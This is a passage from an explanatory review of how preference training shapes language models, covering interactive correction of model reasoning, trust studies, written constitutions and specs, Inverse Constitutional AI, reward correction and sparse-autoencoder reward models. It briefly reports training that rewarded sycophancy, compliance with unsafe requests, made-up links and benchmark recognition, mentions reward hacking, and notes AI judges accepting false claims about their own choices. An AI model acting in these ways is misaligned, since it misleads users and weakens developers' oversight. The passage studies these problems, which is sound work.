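*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) builds such objections into training. An expert marks parts of the input that shouldn't matter, and training penalizes the network for being sensitive to small changes in them. The resulting models generalized much better when test conditions differed from training conditions.

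Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, let a person correct a model's reasons interactively. The system shows a prediction and the words or pixels that most influenced it. If the prediction is right for the wrong reason, the person marks the irrelevant parts. The system then adds copies of the example to the training data, with the same label but random values in those parts, and retrains the model.

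They tested this on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade revealed the correct label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, the network classified 48 percent of the test pictures correctly. Adding one corrected copy of each training picture raised this to 82 percent, and adding more copies raised it above the 85 percent achieved with the penalty from Ross and colleagues. But a program supplied the corrections and always identified the irrelevant pixels correctly, so the experiment doesn't establish how much people's corrections would help.

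Even perfect corrections didn't work on every model. In another task, two rules always gave the same label, and Teso and Kersting corrected the model's explanations to match one rule or the other. A classifier designed to use few features moved toward whichever rule the corrections favored. A similar classifier without that restriction hardly responded, because it could fit the corrected data and still use both rules. A person marking the same pixels for both classifiers would have had real control over only one.

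### Whether correcting a model changes people's trust in it

Seeing a model's reasons can make people trust it less, sometimes rightly. Teso and Kersting had 17 students watch a classifier learn a simple rule about black-and-white images in three sessions, with the same predictions each time. Without explanations, 35 percent of the students believed it had learned the right rule. The share was 65 percent when the explanations highlighted the right pixels by the end, and 12 percent when they kept highlighting the wrong ones.

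Correcting a system's errors may also lower people's trust in it, even when the system is improving. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 people review images from what they believed was an AI face detector. Some fixed its errors by drawing and deleting boxes, while others only marked each result as right or wrong. Those who fixed errors trusted the detector less and judged it less accurate than the others did, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The researchers suspect that fixing errors makes them easier to remember. But only the people who fixed errors had been told that the detector was learning from them, which may have raised their expectations.

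A follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), separated these two explanations and found a weaker effect. It combined some of the earlier data with new participants, for a total of 107. People who fixed errors had a more negative view of how the detector changed over time. The abstract also reports lower trust and lower perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment. Telling people that the detector was learning from them made no significant difference either.

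The follow-up's other two experiments come closer to editing a model's reasons. A classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants could replace these words with ones they found more relevant. Editing the words had no significant effect on trust, perceived accuracy, or how relevant people found the classifier's words, either among the 144 crowd workers in the first experiment or the 94 students in the second.

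In both experiments, the classifier's accuracy stayed at 80 percent and no edit changed the classifier, but participants came to believe it was becoming more accurate, whether or not they had given feedback. These studies measured how correcting a model feels, not whether it gives people control. They also show that a developer can't rely on users to notice when their corrections have had no effect.

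### Do people know why they chose?

Reasons and edits are useful only if people know what influenced their choices, and psychologists have long disagreed about how often they do. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position as a reason.

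In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found a similar problem in RLHF labeling. Fifty people picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of the link between Lucifer and the morning star, but when shown the rejected answer, praised it as "specific and accurate" even though it contained factual errors.

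People may have defended answers they had rejected partly because they forgot their choice, since the two answers no longer appeared side by side. Some people who reported nothing wrong also gave explanations that matched their original choice. Still, people who defend a rejected answer might also accept a plausible but false inference about themselves. This risk was probably lower for participants in the study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, who saw the inferences directly below the two options.

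Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge. Their participants made 100 choices between homes or between films, each with nine listed attributes, and then reported how much weight they gave each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and weights estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

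Participants had some knowledge of their reasons beyond what they could have worked out by remembering their choices. Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about that participant's weights. These observers were less accurate than the participants themselves.

The task probably explains much of the difference from Wu's result. Homes and films are familiar, and the researchers had listed every attribute that could matter. RLHF raters usually compare two unfamiliar texts without such a list. Naming the dimensions, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do, makes labeling more like the home and film task, where people reported their reasons well, provided the list includes the reason that influenced their choice.

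AI judges can also fail to notice when their own choices are misreported. Wu told fifteen language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. When their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, nine of them corrected the false claim almost every time. When they had given only a choice, some corrected it much less often, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 52 percent of the time, up from 1.5 percent. Wu suggests having human raters state their criteria before they choose, so that they can't fit their reasons to the answer afterward, but didn't test this.

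## Can developers inspect and edit what preference training teaches?

The participants in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments could edit only a short list of inferences about themselves. Developers have access to much more of the process, since they write the labeling instructions, own the data, set the training objective and can inspect the reward model's internals. But a precise edit to any of these may change the policy only roughly as intended.

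### Writing the criteria down first

Criteria are easiest to inspect when a developer writes them down before anyone compares answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, uses a list of principles called a constitution. During training, the model critiques and revises its own answers using these principles, so training no longer relies on human feedback alone (Fortune, 2026). A language model can also use the same principles to choose between two answers, and its choices serve as preference labels.

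OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024, break a safety policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "it contains an apology" or "it judges the user." A language model grades the answer against each statement, and training adds a weighted sum of the grades to the reward model's score. Rubrics extend this idea to other qualities. A developer lists the properties a good answer should have, a model scores each answer on every property, and the combined score becomes the reward.

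*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses of rubrics. The writer has to know in advance which properties matter, so a rubric offers little protection against a habit that comes from the training data. Rubrics also usually add up their scores, which is a problem when properties overlap. If one item rewards thoroughness and another rewards detail, a long answer may earn credit twice for the same thing.

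Developers now publish much longer documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's first constitution was mainly a list of separate principles, while the January 2026 version runs to more than 10,000 words and explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic uses the new version to create synthetic training data and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 18 revision that clarified, among other things, how models should handle false premises. Another revision followed on October 29.

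People can make exact edits to a text like OpenAI's Model Spec. In October, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Anyone can compare the old and new versions line by line.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind the latest revision, may accidentally teach something that conflicts with the text, and can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, a problem that writing the Spec more carefully doesn't solve.

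The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* describes Anthropic's concern about a hypothetical model trained always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic. The model might learn to care about the person, or it might learn that completing a required step matters more than helping. Both lessons fit the training examples. Deleting the rule from the rulebook afterward wouldn't remove either lesson from the model's weights.

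Even a reader who wants to follow the text has to interpret it. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares this problem to that of a judge whose precedents support several rules equally well, and who must then choose on other grounds, such as fairness or policy. A model in the same position may fall back on whatever its pretraining favors. OpenAI makes a similar comparison with constitutions and case law, and adds examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers in difficult borderline cases. It has also released test scenarios that cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. These tests can reveal that a model's behavior conflicts with the text, but not why a model passes.

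### Recovering principles from existing labels

Many preference datasets have no written criteria behind them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to reconstruct some from the choices. They look for a constitution c of at most n principles that makes

agreement(original labels, labels from a model that follows c)

as high as possible. A language model first reads each pair, along with the label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the algorithm counts how often it points to the answer that the rater chose. It discards principles that hurt the predictions or rarely apply, then ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect choices.

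High agreement alone is weak evidence that the principles explain anything, because a language model may already share most raters' tastes. On ordinary human labels from the AlpacaEval dataset, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one. A test with reversed labels showed that the principles did contain information about the choices. The researchers reversed all the labels and derived new principles from 65 pairs. On another 65 reversed pairs, a judge with no constitution agreed with 27 percent of the labels, while GPT-4o with the new constitution agreed with 66 percent. When they repeated the test with 324 pairs in each set, the figures were 34 and 61 percent.

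GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, did no better than chance on the reversed labels when it followed the constitutions that GPT-4o had written, so the same constitutions led to different choices depending on which model used them. Findeis and colleagues also describe a constitution as a lossy summary of the data and not the only possible one, so two quite different constitutions could reproduce the labels equally well.

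A developer can edit the resulting list in seconds, but this changes only the choices of a judge that reads it. A reward model already trained on the original labels stays the same. To update that model, the developer has to relabel the data using the new list and train again.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Inverse Constitutional AI describes labels, but a model trained on those labels may learn something else. Bhalla and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire checked their own descriptions by training models. They used Dolci, a public dataset used to train the Olmo models, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been trained on Dolci's example answers through supervised fine-tuning.

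The team trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the model's 24th layer. Such tools often split one concept into many narrow features, so the team grouped features that tend to be active together. They also grouped the preference pairs by the concepts present in either answer, ignoring which answer the label favored. For each concept and pair, they then computed u, the share of the concept's features that appear only in the chosen answer minus the share that appear only in the rejected one. Their main measure compares one group of pairs with the rest:

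Δ = average u inside the group − average u outside it

Suppose the concept is refusal and the group is requests for help with violence. If u averages −0.20 in this group and +0.05 elsewhere, then Δ is −0.25, and training on the labels teaches the model to refuse less in the cases where refusing matters. Subtracting the outside average helps because chosen answers are often longer, which makes many features more common in them regardless of topic.

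A second version of the method starts from the prompts. It can distinguish a dataset that favors refusing dangerous requests from one that favors refusing harmless requests for advice. An overall count of refusals would count both kinds together.

To test these predictions, the researchers trained the model on Dolci's preference pairs with DPO and measured which concepts became more or less common in its answers. The predictions matched the actual changes closely for the version that starts from the answers (R² = 0.9) and less closely for the version that starts from prompts (R² = 0.58). Prompt groups often made up only about 0.1 percent of the data, so their effects were easy to miss. The test prompts came from Dolci, so the result may not hold for situations unlike those in training.

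The search found several unwanted behaviors that the preference data rewarded. Some pairs favored answers that complied with unsafe requests, and standard safety tests confirmed that DPO on Dolci made the model less robust to jailbreaks. Other pairs favored flattering people with speculative physics theories, writing fan fiction on questionable themes, recognizing which benchmark a question came from, and adding links, almost all of them made up, to answers on sensitive topics. Someone writing a rubric beforehand would be unlikely to list all of these behaviors.

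### Explaining a concept away

Developers who know about an unwanted concept can try to train on the same data without teaching the model that concept. Bhalla and colleagues show that four existing techniques for this share one principle, which they call explaining away. If something else already accounts for the concept's presence in the preferred answers, the model is less likely to learn it.

Take flattery. Data filtering removes flattering words or whole pairs, so that flattery no longer predicts the label. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to flatter the user during training. The instruction already makes flattering answers likely, so the weights need to change less to produce them, and the developer leaves it out once training ends. This is the technique that MacDiarmid and colleagues used to keep reward hacking from spreading into other misbehavior. Activation steering achieves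 something similar inside the network by pushing the activations toward flattery during training only. Reward correction changes the score directly:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

Here s measures how strongly answer y expresses the concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The measurement can come from a probe, a sparse-autoencoder feature or a direction in the activations. Putting r′ into the formula for the ideal policy gives

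π′(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) · exp(−λ · s(x, y)/β)

Each additional unit of the concept therefore multiplies an answer's relative probability by exp(−λ/β). A negative λ encourages the concept.

The correction is only as precise as s. Suppose a model can give a neutral, a warm or a flattering answer, all equally likely before training. The reward model gives one point for warmth, which raters value, but it has also learned to give one point for flattery. In the table, the accurate detector responds only to flattery, while the mixed detector scores the flattering answer 1 and the warm answer 0.5. With β = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

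| Answer | Original reward | Probability without correction | Accurate detector, λ = 1 | Mixed detector, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Warm | 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Flattering | 2 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Both corrections remove the flattering answer's advantage over the warm one. With the mixed detector, this takes a λ of 2, which also eliminates the reward for warmth.

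An accurate detector doesn't always help either, if the developer applies it while the model is still learning the reward. DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so the correction has to go into the loss, for example as

−log σ(h(a) − h(b) + λ · [s(a) − s(b)])

where h(y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) is the implicit reward. Recall the labels in which the better answer was always one unit more accurate and one unit longer, so that the weights on accuracy and length had to add up to 2. If the developer sets s to length and λ to 1, the added term accounts for one of the two points, and the learned weights must add up to 1. Training that starts at (0, 0) splits this equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5). It still rewards length, and the weight on accuracy has halved too. With λ = 2, the model learns nothing about either.

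If a finished reward model has weights (1, 1), where the second weight is on length, subtracting one unit of reward per unit of length would leave the intended weights of (1, 0). But a developer would first need to know that the weight on length was 1, and they can't learn that from these labels.

### Planted traits and a real dataset

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the four techniques on traits they had deliberately trained into Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each version of the model to have one of five traits: mentioning goblins, being cheerful, avoiding conflict, writing formally or sounding overconfident. To teach a trait, they rewrote 5 percent of Dolci's example answers and, for 5 percent of the preference prompts, created pairs in which the chosen answer had the trait and the rejected one was neutral. This worked for all five traits, and the model trained to mention goblins did so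 in half of its answers to one set of benchmark prompts.

All four techniques could reduce the planted traits substantially, though by different amounts. In this test, data filtering removed individual words or word fragments. It worked for the goblin trait, which shows up in a few specific words, but was less reliable for broader traits such as conflict avoidance, which may be spread over a whole answer. The test conditions were favorable because the researchers knew exactly which trait to look for and had separate examples for building a detector.

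The formatting habits that Dolci itself taught were harder to separate from one another. DPO made the model use more bold type, emojis, tables, dashes and horizontal lines, all of which a simple text search can count. The team tried to suppress these one at a time. Reward correction and word-level filtering worked best at bringing formatting back toward its pre-DPO level, with little loss on general benchmarks. But suppressing one kind of formatting usually suppressed the others as well. For instance, a probe trained to detect bold type acted more like a general formatting detector.

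Editing sparse-autoencoder features caused fewer of these side effects but also reduced formatting less overall, probably because the autoencoder has split bold type into several features for different contexts. A developer who corrects only one of these features makes a precise edit but misses part of the problem.

The researchers also tested safety in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. DPO on Dolci had made the models comply with more harmful requests but also refuse fewer harmless ones, so restoring the earlier behavior would have brought back unnecessary refusals. Reward correction was the only technique that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. By increasing λ, the researchers could also push the models further toward safety than the data would have taken them, whereas filtering can only keep models from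 learning something in the data. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers dropped it from these results.

Activation steering revealed a different problem, which is that an edit relying on an internal feature can make that feature less useful for control. When the researchers steered toward refusal while training on the chosen answers, the model learned to partly compensate, and the refusal direction then had less effect on it. Steering on the rejected answers, where the data was training the model not to refuse, worked better.

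Narrow habits were the hardest to edit. For physics flattery, questionable fan fiction, benchmark recognition and made-up links, the best technique reduced the habit on average, but the change was statistically significant only for the links. The fan fiction persisted even after the researchers filtered out matching preference pairs, perhaps because the earlier supervised data contained many more similar examples. Editing what one stage teaches also doesn't remove what an earlier stage taught. The model was already highly sycophantic before DPO, and increasing λ only returned it to roughly that level. Very large values reduced its scores on general benchmarks without making it less sycophantic.

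Adding a trait was easier. Reversing the sign of the reward correction made the model steadily more playful as the correction grew stronger, though general performance declined roughly in proportion. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that future methods need to represent how concepts relate to one another. For example, a developer may want to discourage agreement with a false claim while keeping politeness and justified agreement.

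### Changing a weight in the reward model

Reward correction adds a term to the reward but leaves the rest of it hidden. A reward model built from readable features would let a developer directly change the weight causing the problem. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built such a model, called SARM, in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*.

They cut a Llama 3 model off at its middle layer and attached a sparse autoencoder, which they had trained on about a billion tokens of general text. The autoencoder reads the activations at the last token of an answer, because these tend to summarize the whole passage. A final layer then adds up the features:

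r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

Each z is the activity of one feature, and each w is a weight that the model learns from ordinary preference labels. If a developer multiplies one weight wᵢ by c, an answer's score changes by exactly (c − 1)wᵢzᵢ, so the score stays the same when the feature is inactive. SARM uses its features to compute the reward, while Ferrao and colleagues' adapter used named features to change the policy's activations.

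Zhang and colleagues tested such an edit on the feature most closely associated with safe answers. When they changed its weight, scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions in the benchmark RewardBench 2. The distribution of scores for all other answers, including the rejected answers to those questions, barely changed. Scores for a small group of these answers could still have changed a lot without noticeably affecting the overall distribution. The main experiments also measure only reward scores, so they don't establish how much safer a policy trained on the edited reward would be.

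Using readable features didn't clearly make the reward model worse. The table compares SARM with a conventional reward model and with a version of SARM that has a randomly initialized layer of the same size in place of the pretrained autoencoder. "Ties" refers to questions with several equally valid answers.

| Reward model | Parameters | Overall score | Factuality | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
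| SARM | 4.3 billion | 73.6 | 68.5 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
| SARM without the pretrained autoencoder | 4.3 billion | 68.4 | 65.7 | 88.9 | 64.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 (conventional) | 7.5 billion | 71.8 | 69.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| Smaller SARM | 2.7 billion | 64.2 | 58.6 | 87.3 | 55.6 |

SARM's lead over the conventional model comes mostly from ties, and it scores slightly lower on factuality and safety. The two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of readability. The pretrained autoencoder itself added 5.2 points.

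The feature names are a weaker part of the design. GPT-4o wrote them from passages that activate each feature. It labeled one feature "ethical considerations", and two of the three passages printed with it fit that name because they concern privacy and respect, but the third is a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. A developer who raised this feature's weight to encourage ethical answers might also reward polite filler. Another feature, labeled as derogatory and offensive, activates on a fairly mild joke about a bartender and on advice to live frugally and use aliases.

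The number of features also makes inspection difficult. In the paper, the autoencoder for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, with up to 192 active at a time, so finding out why an answer scored well may mean reading nearly 200 contributions. Some features also have no name because they were rarely active in the data used for naming. Developers can't edit a criterion by changing a single weight if the autoencoder doesn't capture it or spreads it over many features.

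*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter list of features, made up of the 128 that appear more often in preferred answers and the 128 that appear more often in rejected ones. A small network is trained to turn them into a score, using less than 1 percent of the trainable parameters of ordinary reward models. When the team used these scores to filter data for DPO, the resulting policies generally did as well as or better than those trained with other reward models. But the network does more than take a weighted sum of the features, so changing one criterion is less straightforward than in SARM. Liu and colleagues didn't edit their reward, and Zhang and colleagues edited theirs without testing a policy, so whether such an edit carries through to the trained policy is still an open question.

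### Leaving some preferences until after training

Another approach is to keep a preference out of the model and apply it when choosing what to do with the model's output. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the economic case for this. It is clearest for a filter that estimates the probability q that a draft answer breaks a safety rule. The developer blocks the draft if

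q ≥ cost of a wrong block / (cost of a wrong block + cost of a missed violation)

If a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If the developer later decides that a missed violation is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1. This change doesn't require retraining the filter or affect the estimate of q, and anyone with access can read the new threshold.

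The alternative is to give missed violations four times the weight during training. Gans argues that this can make the filter worse at telling cases apart. Training usually includes penalties that pull predictions toward the middle, and combined with the weights, they may give a risky draft and a fairly safe one nearly the same score. Changing the threshold later can't then separate them. Gans proves that training without such weights is at least as good for every later decision, provided that adding them reduces the value of learning finer distinctions. This condition can fail for common choices of weights, in which case adding them might even make the filter more informative.

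Gans treats RLHF as a way of building preferences into a language model. The alternative is to apply them afterward, by sampling several answers from a less specialized model and choosing among them by current criteria. Suppose training rewards a fixed mixture of helpfulness and caution, and a hospital later needs a different mixture. A strongly optimized model would give nearly all its probability to the answers that were best for the old mixture, while a less specialized one would still produce a range of answers for the hospital to choose from.

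Gans proves that selection does better than RLHF when the best answers for the two mixtures differ and the KL penalty is weak enough. The proof assumes an ideal selector that can pick the best of all the answers the starting model could give, but a real system has to find those answers by sampling. In the earlier example about the sky, the starting model gave the precise answer 1 percent of the time, so a developer would need 69 samples for an even chance of seeing it once. RLHF with β = 0.5 raised that probability to 59 percent. Gans acknowledges that training does the search in advance, which is worthwhile when users need quick answers and the goal is stable.

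People can also be poor at applying their preferences. Gans cites a study in which radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system but often replaced its confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. Building the preference into the model may work better for such users, though an interface that turns probabilities into a few risk levels could help without retraining.

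Selection also requires a way to score the answers. A reward model trained on preference labels may have learned the wrong criteria, and picking the highest-scoring of many samples will favor answers that it overrates. Postponing the choice makes a faulty criterion easier to replace, but the developer still has to discover the fault.

### Who gets to make the changes

Nearly all of these tools give control to developers rather than to the raters who produced the labels, because they require access to the training data, the model's activations or the reward model's weights. Raters cannot tell whether a developer has filtered out their comparisons or subtracted a concept they favored.

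Overruling raters is sometimes desirable, as when Movva and colleagues reversed labels from LMArena visitors who had preferred unsafe answers. But the same access lets a developer overrule a reasonable preference, perhaps because a model gave a feature a misleading name. It also lets a developer strengthen a trait that raters never asked for, as the playfulness experiment shows.

Written documents open part of this process to outsiders. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, and people outside Anthropic contributed to it. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from across the company approves the final version. In 2025, the company compared the document with the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that they largely agreed with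 it and that the company adopted some changes where they didn't. OpenAI decided which of their objections to accept.

Users have a smaller kind of control, within limits the company sets. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules in October 2026 because it wants style to depend on each user's preferences. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the new text in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. This resembles the editing in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, but it changes only how the model treats that user, not the reward that shaped the model.

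Publishing a specification also doesn't let outsiders check how the company trains a model to follow it. The Model Spec includes a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Anyone can test the finished model's behavior against that commitment, but only people inside the company can see which concepts the training rewarded and with what value of λ.
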